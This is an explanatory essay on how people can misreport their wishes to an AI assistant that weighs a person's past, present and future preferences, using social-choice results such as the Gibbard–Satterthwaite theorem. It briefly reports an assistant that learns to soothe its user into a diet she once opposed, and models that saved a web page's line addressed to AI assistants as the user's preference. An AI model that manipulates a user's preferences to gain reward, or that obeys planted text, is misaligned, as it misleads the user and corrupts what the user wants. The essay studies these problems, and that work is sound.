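# Misreporting one's wishes to an AI assistant that weighs a person's preferences over time

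## How can someone mislead an assistant that is working for them?

AI assistants carry out tasks for people, such as booking travel and answering messages, and make a growing number of small choices without asking first. Most work on getting them to do what people want assumes that each person has one stable set of preferences. But preferences change, and an assistant that remembers its user for years will encounter conflicting wishes from different times. It could follow whatever the user said last, or it could also give some weight to what they wanted before and will want later. The second approach gives the user a reason to misreport their wishes. Voting theorists have long studied a similar problem in elections, where a voter can sometimes get a better result by marking a ballot dishonestly, but hardly anyone has studied it among one person's wishes at different times.

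*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) illustrates the conflict with a hypothetical woman named Alice, who has health problems and asks her assistant to help her eat better. She also tells it to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later, she asks it to disregard both instructions and order her fast food.

The assistant cannot simply do what Alice prefers, because her earlier plan conflicts with her current order. Refusing the order respects the plan but overrides an adult who is asking for dinner, and placing it does the opposite. Waiting to see which outcome makes her happy does not help either, because the assistant can influence what she is happy with. In a second version of the story, the assistant was rewarded in training for Alice's later satisfaction. It learned that soothing her worries works better than urging her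 to eat well, and Alice ends up sincerely content with a diet that might have horrified her at the start.

Carroll and colleagues have a term for such cases. A situation is normatively ambiguous if no single course of action is best by every set of preferences the person could come to have. Their smallest example is Bob, whose assistant can either show him conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob as he is wants the assistant never to show them, even if he should one day become a believer. Bob the believer would want it always to show them, even if he should one day stop believing. The paper assumes that the assistant knows all of this perfectly, and the ambiguity remains. (It goes on to compare eight objectives an assistant might pursue, and finds fault with each.)

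### Averaging over a life

Philosophers had met the same puzzle in ordinary life. Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, begins from a decision he had struggled with for over a decade, whether to adopt a child, knowing that parenthood might well change what he valued. His answer treats the person as a group whose members are that person's past, present and future selves. The chooser should take the option with the highest weighted average of the members' utilities, where a utility is a number for how strongly a self wants an outcome. In slightly simplified notation:

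V(a) = Σₛ P(s | a) × [α₁U₁(a, s) + α₂U₂(a, s) + … + αₙUₙ(a, s)]

Here a is an act open to the person, such as taking a job, and V(a) is its overall score. A state s is one full way that things might turn out, including how the person's values develop, and Σₛ sums over all states. P(s | a) is the probability of s if the person does a, according to the person's current beliefs. U₁(a, s) is the utility that the self at time 1 gives to doing a in state s, U₂(a, s) is the same for the self at time 2, and so on up to time n. Each α is the weight of one self, a number from 0 to 1, and the weights sum to 1. Pettigrew also lets the weights differ between states.

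The chooser needs to average only the person's utilities over time, not their beliefs. Beliefs are meant to be true, and a reasonable person's current beliefs already take account of what they know about their earlier and later beliefs. A self has grounds to complain if the chooser ignores its wants, but not if the chooser relies on the best available evidence.

Pettigrew's worked example is Aneri, who has two offers, one to train as a police officer and one to work as a conservation officer. At present she gives police work a utility of 3 and conservation a utility of 5. She knows that people's values tend to drift towards those of their workplace, and expects that as a police officer she would come to give police work a utility of 10. In the conservation job her values would not change, so she would still give conservation a 5. If we leave out her past selves and give her present self a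 weight of α and her future self a weight of 1 − α, police work scores 3α + 10(1 − α), and conservation scores 5 whatever α is. Police work scores higher if α is below 5/7, or about 0.71. At a weight of 0.6, it scores 5.8 against 5 for conservation.

The arithmetic makes sense only if all the numbers are on the same scale. Pettigrew compares mixing scales to averaging the Earth's temperature from Celsius readings in one hemisphere and Fahrenheit readings in the other. He also holds that the strength of a desire is a real quantity in the mind, which shows in how disappointed people are when they miss out and how much they will risk to get what they want. Misreporting depends on this too, since people can exaggerate a wish only if there is a fact about how strong it is.

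The weights are harder to pin down. Burri (2022), in *Review of Richard Pettigrew's Choosing for Changing Selves*, points out that the strictly rational part of the theory requires only that they add up to one. Her test case is Pettigrew's Fernando, who can sign an irrevocable agreement to send a tenth of his pension to charity. He wants to sign now, but knows that in retirement he would rather spend the money on portraits of himself and his pets. Whether the formula favours signing depends on the weights. Pettigrew argues for giving more weight to selves who share one's memories and values, and some to past selves whose sacrifices one still benefits from. Burri replies with the case of Fernanda, who wants the portraits now and will favour charity later. Weighting her selves by closeness to the present one seems to give the wrong answer. If an assistant used the formula, whoever set its weights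 would have no agreed standard for defending them to a user who objected.

### Why honesty can cost something

Pettigrew wrote his formula for a person deliberating alone, such as Aneri, who has nobody to deceive. Having an assistant apply the formula extends his proposal. The person then reports her wishes and the assistant relies on that report, so she can mislead it.

From here on, the present self means the person at the time they instruct the assistant. The absent selves are the same person at earlier and later times, whom the assistant knows only through records and forecasts. An aggregation rule is what the assistant uses to turn the wishes from these different times into one choice, and Pettigrew's weighted average is one example. A ballot is what the rule takes as one self's wishes, whether that self reported them or the assistant found them in a record or forecast them.

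Suppose that Aneri's assistant will accept one of the two offers for her, using the weighted average with a weight of 0.6 on her present self. She truthfully reports her utilities as 3 for police work and 5 for conservation, and the assistant signs her up for the police. Judged by her present utilities, telling the truth has left her two points worse off. If she had reported 1 for police work, its score would have fallen to 4.6 and the assistant would have taken the conservation job.

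Any care Aneri has for her later selves is already part of her 3 and her 5. The rule then adds the later self's wishes, with a weight she did not choose, so she and the assistant have the same goal only when the average happens to rank the options as she does.

By contrast, an assistant that simply obeys in effect puts all the weight on the present self, so Aneri gets the conservation job by asking for it and would gain nothing by exaggerating. But such an assistant also obeys each later self in turn, so it would follow Alice's instruction to refuse fast food only until she reversed it.

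Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, studies a closely related problem. In one example, a user at work wants calm music but also loves a certain singer, whose songs are distracting and keep the user listening for longer. The platform earns from listening time. In Shirali's model, the user's reflective side decides whether to play a track, and the impulsive side decides how long to keep listening. If the singer's tracks hold the user twice as long as calm ones, the reflective side has to turn down more than half of them before the platform can expect to earn more from calm music, and each refusal gives up a song the user would have enjoyed. Shirali proves that this sacrifice is worthwhile only for users who look far enough ahead, and that a small extra effort, such as one more click to signal disinterest, can greatly reduce how far ahead they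 need to look.

These users' tactics are easy to sympathise with because they are protecting their considered interests against a company's pursuit of revenue. An assistant that weighs a person's preferences over their whole life has no revenue at stake, but the person still has an incentive to shape what it infers whenever their goal differs from the assistant's.

### Overstating and disowning

Overstating means reporting a present wish as stronger or more extreme than it is. Aneri does this when she gives police work a false 1, which widens the gap between the two jobs from two points to four. A more everyday example is someone who would quite like Friday off but tells a scheduling assistant that Friday is absolutely essential, expecting it to weigh the wish against last month's resolution to save leave for the summer.

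Disowning means telling the assistant in advance that one will not object later, or that any later objections should not count. For example, someone who changed the dates of their last three trips might choose a cheap non-refundable plane ticket and assure the assistant that the dates are final. Or they might tell it to ignore any later complaints.

In Pettigrew's formula, overstating changes the present self's utilities, while disowning changes terms that belong to another self. The assurance that the dates are final changes the forecast of what a later self will want, and the instruction to take no notice sets that self's weight to zero. Of these two, only the assurance can be false, because the instruction is a demand, and it may be sincere, as Alice's was. The instruction still belongs with the false assurance because it removes the same wishes from the count, and because the natural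 way to defend it is to claim that those wishes will be weak, confused or not really one's own.

People already make such demands of simpler software. *SwitchTube* (2026), a paper on tools for digital wellbeing, describes a user who resolves to spend no more than thirty minutes a day on Facebook and installs a browser extension that locks them out after that. The extension is a commitment device, an arrangement by which a person restricts or penalises their own later choices. Its designers have to decide how strict to make it. Apple's Screen Time has an "Ignore Limit" button that lets users override their earlier decision immediately, whereas a lock without such a button gives their later wishes no weight. An assistant that weighs wishes would have to be stricter than Screen Time but more flexible than the lock.

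### Changes of mind and honest mistakes

A person's wishes can change without the person having lied about them. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews how common such changes are. Adolescents care more than older people about novelty and the approval of their peers, while older people care more about close relationships. Hunger and arousal change how impatient people are and how they judge risks. Preferences also change simply because time passes. People often plan to wait for a better reward while both rewards are far off, then switch to the quicker one as it comes within reach. Economists call this switch's cause, the extra weight people give to the present, present bias. A report is a misreport only if it differs from what the person wanted when they made it, so a different wish later does not by itself show that they misreported.

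Pettigrew also distinguishes a change of values from a passing temptation. Bill, a lifelong atheist, is terrified on his deathbed and wants a priest. Brenda, also an atheist, converts after being moved by Michelangelo's *Pietà*. Days later, she is dying after a car accident and asks for a priest too. Pettigrew thinks that Brenda's values have changed, but that Bill's have not and terror is keeping him from acting on them. Many economists would disagree and treat temptation as a real, if short-lived, change in what the person wants. What Alice's later ballot contains depends on which view is right. If her craving is only temptation, she still values healthy eating even when she asks for fast food. If it is a real preference, her ballot is for fast food. The distinction also gives the present self an excuse to have a later objection struck out, by calling it temptation in advance.

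People also misreport their preferences by honest mistake. Lai, Buçinca and colleagues (2026), in *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance*, showed 50 people pairs of imaginary emails and asked which of the two they would rather have AI help drafting. Across 750 choices, the effort of writing the email was the main influence and its urgency had no overall effect. Yet when asked afterwards to rank their reasons, the participants put urgency first, though they had no reason to mislead. The ranking was close (an average position of 2.06 for urgency against 2.18 for effort), so the mistake was smaller than a complete reversal, but a rule built on what people said about themselves predicted their choices less well than one built on what they chose (57.7% against 61.3%). *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026) makes the related point that an AI agent can go wrong because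 people cannot put all of their preferences into words.

These errors differ from overstating in purpose, since a person who overstates chooses the report for its effect on the outcome. The assistant sees only the report, so a mistaken 1 affects the average exactly as a dishonest 1 does.

### The only self who can speak

When Alice first instructs her assistant, her later self, who will want fast food, is not there to argue, and by the time she is, the earlier Alice can no longer reply. Parfit (1984), discussing a boy who starts smoking with hardly a thought for the man he will be in fifty years, compared future selves to future generations. We can harm them, but they "have no vote" and cannot defend themselves because they do not yet exist. Parfit concluded that great imprudence is morally wrong. In a summary for general readers, Open for Debate's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2021), Pettigrew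 makes a similar point about power, that the current self decides for the whole collective of selves until the next one takes over.

An aggregation rule counts the preferences of a person's earlier and later selves, but someone else has to supply those preferences. The assistant must forecast what later selves will want. In Aneri's case, it must forecast the preferences of a person whom its own decision would bring about, since the contented police officer exists only if she joins the police. For earlier selves the assistant has records, but the records that today's assistants keep are crude. In *Remembered as Brief*, Cahyono (2026) tested five models on 100 everyday decisions and varied only what the assistant remembered about the user. One stored line, saying that the user prefers short, simple answers, made every model more likely to leave out information critical to the decision. For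 Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the share of answers with such a gap rose from 16% to 64%. Someone who once asked for brevity probably still wanted a carbon monoxide warning when asking where to put a generator. In another test, the user had expressed no such preference, but two of the models read a web page containing one line addressed to AI assistants and saved it as the user's own preference every time.

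Cahyono was studying missing warnings, and the experiments did not involve weighing a person's preferences at one time against those at another. They do show how an assistant can get the preferences of a past or future self wrong even when nobody in the conversation lies. The present self can choose what to report about itself, and can also tell the assistant what to believe about the earlier and later selves. The earlier self cannot correct the record, and the later self cannot yet dispute the forecast.

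## What does the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem prove, and does it cover one person's selves?

One way to deal with misreporting would be to find an aggregation rule under which no one ever benefits from it. Voting theorists have searched for such rules for elections, and their main result, the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, is that when three or more outcomes are possible, the only such rules are dictatorships.

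Endriss (2024), in *Strategic Manipulation in Voting*, illustrates the problem with a simplified version of the 2000 presidential election in Florida. Bush is the first choice of 49% of voters, Gore of 40% and Nader of 11%, and Nader's supporters all prefer Gore to Bush. The candidate with the most first choices wins, so Bush wins. If Nader's supporters had named Gore as their favourite, Gore would have won with 51%, giving them their second choice instead of their last.

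In 1961 the philosopher Michael Dummett and the mathematician Robin Farquharson conjectured that every serious voting system sometimes rewards a voter for casting a false ballot. Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, proved this for systems that don't involve chance, and the economist Mark Satterthwaite published an independent proof in 1975.

### Three selves choose a holiday

Gibbard and Satterthwaite proved their theorem for groups of people. We can also apply it to one person by treating that person's selves at different times as the voters.

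Suppose an assistant is booking a holiday and has four options: the seaside (a), the mountains (b), a city (c) and staying at home (d). Last winter's messages show that the past self ranked them b, a, c, d. The assistant forecasts that the future self, looking back on the trip, will rank them the same way. The present self would rather swim and ranks them a, b, c, d. The assistant combines the three rankings using the Borda count, which gives 3 points to the first option in each ranking, 2 to the second, 1 to the third and 0 to the last.

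| Option | Points from past and future selves | Total if the present self reports a, b, c, d | Total if the present self reports a, c, d, b |
|---|---|---|---|
| a (seaside) | 4 | 7 | 7 |
| b (mountains) | 6 | 8 | 6 |
| c (city) | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| d (home) | 0 | 0 | 1 |

If the present self is honest, the mountains win by 8 points to 7. If it reports a, c, d, b, the seaside wins by 7 to 6. The lie leaves the seaside's score unchanged but lowers the mountains' score by ranking them below two options that the present self likes less. It has to rank the mountains last, since putting them third would produce a tie at 7. In *CSC304 Lecture 15*, Shah uses the same rankings for three ordinary voters and gives Borda's reply to his critics, that the scheme was "intended only for honest men".

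### The exact statement

The theorem concerns rules that take a ranking from each of two or more voters and return one winner, without using chance. Voters may submit any ranking, and at least three options can each win under some set of ballots. Every such rule is either dictatorial, meaning that one fixed voter's favourite among the possible winners always wins, or not strategy-proof, meaning that at least one voter would gain from a false ballot in at least one situation.

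Let R₁, …, Rₙ be the true rankings of n voters and let f be the rule. Then f is strategy-proof if, for every voter i, every set of true rankings and every false ballot R′ᵢ, voter i likes f(R₁, …, Rᵢ, …, Rₙ) at least as much as f(R₁, …, R′ᵢ, …, Rₙ).

The theorem covers only rules with at least three possible winners, which excludes some rules that are safe from lying. If the assistant books the mountains every year whatever anyone wants, nobody can gain by lying to it. With only two options, a majority vote is also safe, because voting against one's favourite can never help it win.

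Very few rules are strategy-proof once there are three options. Two voters can each submit six rankings, which makes 36 combinations, and a rule has to name a winner for each. Suppose we require only that an option win if both voters put it first. Bonanno calculates in *Misrepresentation of Preferences* that this leaves 3²⁴ possible rules, or about 282 billion. By the theorem, exactly two of them are strategy-proof, one that always picks the first voter's top choice and one that always picks the second voter's.

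Pettigrew's weighted average uses utilities rather than rankings, but this does not avoid the problem. Gibbard derived the voting result from a broader theorem about game forms, which are procedures in which the players' actions together determine the outcome. He proved that only a trivial game form can guarantee every player, whatever their preferences, an action that is best no matter what the others do. Reporting utilities to an assistant that averages them is a game form, so the theorem applies to it too. Reporting utilities also gives people more ways to lie, since they can exaggerate a preference without changing its place in the order.

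Aneri had only two options, police work and conservation, and still gained by lying. Some rules for choosing between two options never reward lying, such as taking the police job only if both selves prefer it, but the weighted average can reward it.

### Why only dictatorships survive

The proof is short for two voters and three options. If the voters are a person's past and present selves, and a strategy-proof rule lets each of the options a, b and c win under some ballots, then one self must be a dictator. Shah shows this in four steps, and Endriss explains the reasoning for the first.

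1. *A winner that loses no ground goes on winning.* Suppose a wins, and one self then changes its ballot but keeps a above everything it was above before. Could b win now? If the new ballot ranks a above b, a self that sincerely held the new ranking would do better by submitting the old one. If the new ballot ranks b above a, then so did the old one, and a self that sincerely held the old ranking would do better by submitting the new one. Either way somebody could gain by lying, and we assumed that nobody can. The same goes for c.

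2. *An option cannot win if both selves prefer some other option to it.* Some set of ballots makes a win. Move a to the top of both ballots and, by step 1, it still wins, however the selves order the rest. So a wins whenever both put it first. Now suppose that b won although both selves preferred a. Moving a to the top of both ballots would cost b no ground, so b would still win. But a has to win when both put it first, so this is impossible.

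3. *In a direct clash, one self turns out to have the power to force its favourite.* Let the present self report a, b, c and the past self b, a, c. Both prefer a to c, so c cannot win. Suppose that a wins, and let the past self move a to the bottom, reporting b, c, a. Still c cannot win, because both prefer b to it. Nor can b win, because a past self whose true ranking was b, a, c would then have gained by this lie. So a wins even though the past self puts it last. By step 1, a then wins whenever the present self puts it first, whatever the past self reports. If b had won the original clash, the same reasoning would show that the past self can force b.

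4. *Power over one option spreads to all of them.* Suppose the present self can force a. Then the past self cannot force c, because if one put a first and the other put c first, both options would have to win. Now repeat step 3 with the present self favouring b and the past self favouring c. One of them must be able to force its favourite, and it cannot be the past self, so the present self can force b. Swapping b and c shows that it can force c too. The present self is a dictator. If the past self had won the clash in step 3, it would have become the dictator in the same way.

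Step 4 needs the third option. With only a and b, there would be no contradiction in letting each self force a, so that b wins only when both want it. Longer proofs extend the result to any number of voters.

### Does a single life meet the conditions?

Among one person's selves over time, a dictator is the one self whose wishes decide the outcome. An assistant that always obeys the latest instruction makes the present self a dictator over each choice. An assistant that held Alice to her original diet whatever she said afterwards would make a past self the dictator, and one that did only what she would approve of in old age would make a future self the dictator. None of her selves could gain by misreporting its own wishes to any of these assistants, but each assistant ignores all of her selves except one.

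The condition of a single winner usually holds, since an assistant that books a holiday has to book a particular one, but sometimes the assistant offers a shortlist. Endriss describes the Duggan–Schwartz theorem, which extends the result to rules that return several winners. It again assumes that there are at least three options, and that each can be the only one on the list under some ballots. An optimist judges a shortlist by its best item and a pessimist by its worst. If neither kind of voter can ever gain by lying, then one particular voter's favourite is always on the list. For rules that use chance, Gibbard found in 1978 that there is only a little more room to prevent voters from gaining by lying.

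The theorem applies only when at least three outcomes are possible. Several of the usual examples have only two, such as whether Fernando signs the pension agreement. Most requests have more, and ordering dinner or booking a flight can have dozens.

Splitting the choice into either-or questions does not prevent misreporting. Suppose the present self ranks three holidays a, b, c, the past self b, c, a and the future self c, a, b. The assistant holds a majority vote between a and b, and then another between the winner and c. With honest votes, a beats b and then loses to c, which is the present self's last choice. If the present self votes for b in the first round, b beats a and then c, so the present self gets its second choice instead. The procedure as a whole still has three possible outcomes, even though each vote has only two options.

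The requirement that voters may submit any ranking is easier to question. If the options lie on a scale, such as how much to save, some rankings are so odd that a rule might reasonably ignore them. Berga, Moreno and Nicolò (2021) show in *Undominated rules with three alternatives in an almost unrestricted domain* that, with three options, excluding just one of the six possible rankings is enough to allow a strategy-proof rule that treats all voters alike. Their motivating case is the French presidential election of 2002, in which hardly anyone seems to have ranked Jospin first, Le Pen second and Chirac third.

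In their model, nobody has the ranking c, a, b. The rule picks a if it is anyone's favourite. Otherwise it picks b if that is anyone's favourite, and it picks c only if everyone puts c first. Voters can't gain by lying under this rule. A voter who wants c but is getting b could only change the result to a, and that voter prefers b to a because the ranking c, a, b is ruled out.

If an assistant is planning someone's evening, a might be staying in, b a short run and c a long run. The excluded ranking puts the long run first, staying in second and the short run last. A runner could have this ranking because they think a short run isn't worth having to shower afterwards. Suppose one of the runner's selves ranks the options this way, another likes the short run best, and none likes staying in best. The assistant will plan a short run, but the first self can avoid it by claiming to like staying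 in best. The rule also lets any one self keep the person at home, so someone with many selves over a long life would run very little.

An assistant could rely on such exclusions for particular kinds of choice if it had good evidence for them. An exclusion that had to hold for every self a person might become would be hard to justify, because their tastes can change a great deal over the years.

### Which self gains, and how often?

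The theorem guarantees only that some voter can gain from a false ballot in some situation. That situation might be rare, and the voter who gains might not be the present self.

*A Quantitative Version of the Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorem for Three Alternatives* (2011) examines how rare successful lies can be. Suppose a rule for choosing among three options is far from being a dictatorship and far from having only two possible winners. If a randomly chosen voter submits a random false ballot, the lie succeeds with a probability too large to neglect, so such a rule can't limit successful lies to a few rare cases. However, one person's selves probably agree with each other more often than randomly chosen voters would, and when they agree, none of them gains by lying.

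The present self also tends to know more than an ordinary voter. To win the seaside holiday, it had to know that the other two ballots put the mountains first. Voters in an election usually have to guess how others will vote, which can make a rule harder to manipulate. Endriss mentions that the veto rule, under which each person votes against one option, is strategy-proof if voters know only which option is set to win. The present self remembers much of what it used to want, and may be able to ask the assistant what it forecasts the future self will want.

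A rule can be open to manipulation even if some voters never have a reason to lie. Bonanno describes one for three voters and three options. Voter 1's favourite gets 1.5 points, the favourites of voters 2 and 3 get 1 point each, and the option with the most points wins. If voters 2 and 3 agree, their option has 2 points and voter 1 cannot stop it. If they disagree, whatever voter 1 puts first wins. Voter 1 has no reason to lie in either case.

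Voter 2 sometimes has a reason to lie. Suppose voter 2's true ranking is b, a, c, while voter 1 puts c first and voter 3 puts a first. If voter 2 votes honestly, c wins with 1.5 points, but if voter 2 claims to like a best, a wins with 2.

The present self can take voter 1's place. The assistant then follows the past and future selves when they agree, and the present self when they do not. All three selves have some influence, yet the present self never gains by misreporting its wishes. This is consistent with the theorem because the selves who could gain are the past and future ones, who cannot speak when the assistant chooses. If only the present self can lie, a rule only has to keep that one voter from gaining by lying, and many non-dictatorial rules do.

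### Letting the present self choose from a menu

These rules all offer the present self a menu. Gonczarowski, Heffetz and Thomas (2022), in *Strategyproofness-Exposing Descriptions of Matching Mechanisms*, study systems that match people to places, such as doctors to hospitals. They define a person's menu as the set of places the person could get by changing only their own ranking, with everyone else's rankings fixed. They build on the economist Peter Hammond's 1979 result that a matching system is strategy-proof exactly when it always gives each person their favourite place from their menu.

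A person's own report cannot change their menu, so if they always get their favourite option from it, they can't do better than report honestly. If they ever get anything else, some false report would have got them their favourite. This argument considers one person at a time and doesn't depend on anything specific to matching, so we can apply it to one self in a vote.

The Borda count fails this test. In the holiday example, the past and future selves together give the mountains 6 points, the seaside 4, the city 2 and home 0. The present self can add at most 3 points to any option, so only the mountains and the seaside can win, and these two make up its menu. It prefers the seaside, but if it votes honestly, the mountains win. Under Bonanno's rule, the menu contains one option when the absent selves agree and all three when they disagree, and an honest present self always gets its favourite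 option on the menu.

A simpler rule of this kind has the past self strike out its worst of three options and lets the present self choose between the other two. The present self cannot bring back the option that was struck out, so it gains nothing by misreporting which of the two it prefers. The rule is not dictatorial. If the past self ranks the options b, a, c and the present self ranks them a, b, c, the past self strikes out c and the present self chooses a, so the past self does not get its favourite. If the past self's ranking is b, c, a instead, it strikes out a, and the present self gets its second choice, b.

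Economists have studied similar arrangements among several people. Börgers and Li (2018), in *Strategically Simple Mechanisms*, describe "delegation mechanisms", in which one agent narrows the possible outcomes and the others then choose under a rule that gives them no reason to lie. In one of their examples, a seller names a price no higher than a fixed cap, and the buyer accepts or refuses. The buyer only has to compare the price with what the object is worth to them, while the seller's best price depends on the seller's beliefs about the buyer.

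Their voting examples suggest how to include the future self as well. If the first agent leaves only two options, the others can safely decide between them by majority vote. For an assistant, the past self could cut the list to two, and the assistant could then take the cheaper option unless the present self and the forecast of the future self both favoured the more expensive one. But if the first agent leaves three or more options to several others, the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem applies again to the remaining agents, and a strategy-proof rule has to let one of them decide alone.

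A menu may also help people see that honesty is safe. Gonczarowski and colleagues note that people often misreport even in strategy-proof systems, possibly because they cannot see this, and suggest describing the system to each participant as a choice from a menu. An assistant could do the same by showing the present self the two remaining options and asking it to pick one, instead of asking for a full ranking and doing the calculation out of sight. A minimum savings balance that an earlier self set, and that the present self cannot spend below, also works as a menu.

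### How the problem comes back

Since the strike-out rule is not dictatorial and can produce all three outcomes, the theorem implies that somebody can gain by lying. The present self cannot, so it must be the past self.

Alice plans Friday's dinner on Monday by striking out the option she reports as worst, and on Friday she chooses between the remaining two. On Monday she prefers cooking something healthy to a takeaway, and a takeaway to skipping dinner. She expects that by Friday she will prefer the takeaway to cooking and still rank skipping dinner last. If she honestly strikes out skipping dinner, she will order the takeaway on Friday. If she instead claims that a takeaway would be worse than no dinner, she will have to choose between cooking and going hungry, and she will cook. If a is the takeaway, b is cooking and c is skipping dinner, the past self's ranking is (b, a, c) and the present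 self's is (a, b, c). The past self gets b instead of a by striking out a.

The lie can backfire. Suppose Friday's Alice is ill and would rather skip dinner than do anything else. The lie removed the takeaway and left skipping dinner available, so she skips it, which is the outcome Monday's Alice liked least. An honest strike would have ruled that out. Monday's Alice's best move depends on a guess about someone who will choose later, as the seller's does in Börgers and Li's example.

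Monday's Alice could have lied on Monday, though not on Friday, and she had a motive to lie if she knew how the assistant would use her answer. Every self is the present one at some point and leaves a record for later selves. Protecting Friday's choice from Friday's Alice therefore gives Monday's Alice a reason to misreport.

A longer chain of selves makes the guessing harder. Börgers and Li consider three agents who take turns striking out one of four options, and the remaining option wins. The last agent needs no beliefs about the others. The second has to consider how the first agent's beliefs might relate to what the last one wants, and the first has to consider what the second believes about that. Someone whose assistant remembered several rounds of such choices would face a similar calculation each time they ruled out an option. Many people would not bother, and if they just ruled out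 whatever they liked least, they would be reporting their preferences honestly.

A more direct danger is that, if the assistant uses today's choice to help decide what to offer tomorrow, the present self might pass over what it wants today to influence later offers, as the music listeners in Shirali's model do. The strike-out rule makes honesty the best policy only for a present self that cares about nothing beyond the current choice. Keeping today's choice out of the record would remove the motive to misreport, but the assistant would then learn nothing from the person's choices.

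The menu also must not depend on what the present self says about the other selves. Suppose Friday's Alice could persuade the assistant that her Monday note was a slip, and that she had meant to cross out the option of skipping dinner instead. The takeaway would return to the menu and she would order it, having misreported only her earlier self's wishes, not her present ones. To prevent this, the assistant would have to fix the menu from Monday's record without letting Friday's Alice reinterpret it, which would be harsh if the note really had been a slip.

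Future selves are harder to protect, because they have left no record that could be used to fix a menu. The theorem assumes that each voter fills in only their own ballot. On that assumption, an assistant that followed only its forecast of what Alice will want at seventy would be strategy-proof, because her present wishes would not affect it. But Alice could tell the assistant that she will still love fast food at seventy, and if it believed her, she would get her takeaway.

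## How does overstating a present wish pay off?

Someone who reports only a ranking can lie only by reordering the options. But people usually tell an assistant how much they want something, and they can exaggerate that as much as the assistant will accept.

Suppose that someone receives a bonus at work and asks an assistant to decide what share of it to spend on travel, saving the rest. On this scale, 0 means spending none of it and 1 means spending all of it. Last year's messages show that the past self would have spent 0.2. The present self wants to spend 0.6, and the assistant forecasts that the future self will wish they had spent 0.3. The assistant takes the mean of the three. If the present self is honest, the mean is about 0.37. If it claims to want to spend the whole bonus, the mean is 0.5, which is a good deal closer to 0.6. (An assistant that took the median instead would spend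 0.3 in both cases.)

The present self has a third of the weight, so it has to overstate its wish by three points for every point it wants to move the result. To get exactly 0.6, it would have to report 1.3, which is off the scale, so its best lie is 1. A present self with a more moderate wish can do better. If it wanted to spend 0.4, an honest report would give 0.3, but a report of 0.7 would give exactly 0.4, the same result as if the other two selves had no weight.

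### Putting every self on the same scale

The size of the bonus limits how much a person can overstate a wish to spend it, but there is no limit on the strength of desire they can report. Aneri falsely gave police work a 1, but she could have given it minus 100, which would have outweighed almost anything her later self might want.

One way to impose a ceiling is the zero-one rule, which Pettigrew discusses among several methods of putting different selves on one scale. Each self's worst option gets 0, its best gets 1, and the others fall in between. Suppose the assistant is planning a free Saturday by adding up the utilities of the past and present selves:

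| Option | Past self | Present self, honest | Total | Present self, overstating | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a (music festival) | 0.4 | 1 | 1.4 | 1 | 1.4 |
| b (hike) | 1 | 0.7 | 1.7 | 0 | 1 |
| c (clearing the garage) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the present self reports its wishes honestly, it goes hiking, but if it claims that the hike would be as bad as clearing the garage, it goes to the festival. Any report below 0.4 for the hike would also have led to the festival.

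The common scale still helps the absent selves, because the present self can't claim to prefer the festival to the hike by more than 1, however much it exaggerates. If a future self also counted, and both absent selves preferred the hike by 0.6, the hike would win whatever the present self said.

Pettigrew rejects the zero-one rule because it can distort a person's utilities even when nobody lies. In his example, Michael keeps imagining more horrifying outcomes. Each new one becomes the 0 on his scale and pushes everything else up, so his utility for a lemon ice cream rises although he likes it no better than before.

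The same flaw in an assistant would let the present self tilt the result without a single false report. Suppose the present self asks the assistant to consider a skydive as well. It thinks a skydive would be exactly as bad as clearing the garage, so its own numbers stay the same. But the past self was terrified of heights and ranked the skydive below the garage by twice the distance between the garage and the hike. With the skydive at 0, the past self's other utilities become 0.67 for the garage, 0.8 for the festival and 1 for the hike. The festival now wins by 1.8 to 1.7, because adding a skydive that neither self wanted shrank the past self's preference for the hike over the festival from 0.6 to 0.2.

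Pettigrew's solution relies on comparing differences. He thinks people can judge when a change in how much they value one outcome is as large as the gap between how much they now value two outcomes, and that two such judgments are enough to fix a common scale. This is plausible for someone deliberating alone, but if an assistant does the adding up, the present self supplies the comparisons and can misstate them. Aneri's utility for police work would rise from 3 to 10, which is three and a half times today's two-point gap between the jobs. If she says the rise would be only twice that gap, the assistant puts her later utility at 7. Police work then scores 4.6, and she gets the conservation job because she made her present preference look larger relative to the coming change than it is.

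### When overstating backfires

An exaggerated report can also push the result too far. If the person who wanted to spend 0.4 of the bonus claims 1 instead of 0.7, the assistant spends 0.5, which misses by the same 0.1 as an honest report would have.

In elections, a lie about one's preferences can help if some like-minded voters tell it but hurt if too many do, which Slinko and White (2008) call "strategic overshooting" in *Is It Ever Safe to Vote Strategically?* In one of their examples, 80 voters choose among A, B and C, and each ballot gives 3 points to its first choice and 1 to its second. Thirty voters rank the options A, B, C, twenty rank them B, A, C, and thirty rank them C, B, A. If everyone votes honestly, B wins with 120 points, against 110 for A and 90 for C.

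The first thirty voters would rather have A. Each of them who falsely puts C second takes a point from B and gives it to C. If between 11 and 19 of them do this, B and C both end up below 110 points, and A wins. If all thirty do it, C wins with 120 points, and the liars have elected the option they like least. None of them can tell in advance how many others will lie.

Exaggerations can add up over time because the assistant keeps records, and several past selves with similar wishes may each have exaggerated. Suppose that the past and present selves both want to spend 0.4 of a bonus and the future self will want to spend 0.1. The mean of their true wishes is 0.3. Either of the first two could raise it to 0.4 by claiming 0.7, but if both claim 0.7, the assistant spends 0.5. It may spend even more if it bases its forecast of the future self on those inflated records. A present self that remembered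 the earlier exaggeration would do best to report an honest 0.4, because the past claim of 0.7 already raises the mean to 0.4. Many people won't remember, particularly if they exaggerate out of habit.

The risk of overshooting doesn't always deter voters from lying. Slinko and White prove that any non-dictatorial voting rule with at least three possible winners sometimes allows a voter a safe lie, which can help the voter and cannot hurt them, however many like-minded voters tell it too. The simplest case is a voter whose least favourite option is about to win, since lying can't make the result worse for them. An assistant should therefore expect the most exaggerated claims from a present self that thinks it is about to get its worst outcome.

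### An assistant that expects exaggeration

The assistants in these examples take users' reports at face value. An assistant with more experience of its users would discount those reports. Suppose people report 0.1 more than they want, and the assistant learns to subtract 0.1. A user now has to add 0.2 to get the same advantage as before. The assistant learns to subtract that too, and reports rise until they cluster at the top of the scale, where nobody can add any more.

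Ottaviani and Squintani (2015) point out that in economists' standard models, a listener who expects a slanted message corrects for the slant, so the speaker cannot deceive it. The listener still learns less than it would from honest reports. Ottaviani and Squintani also study audiences naive enough to be fooled.

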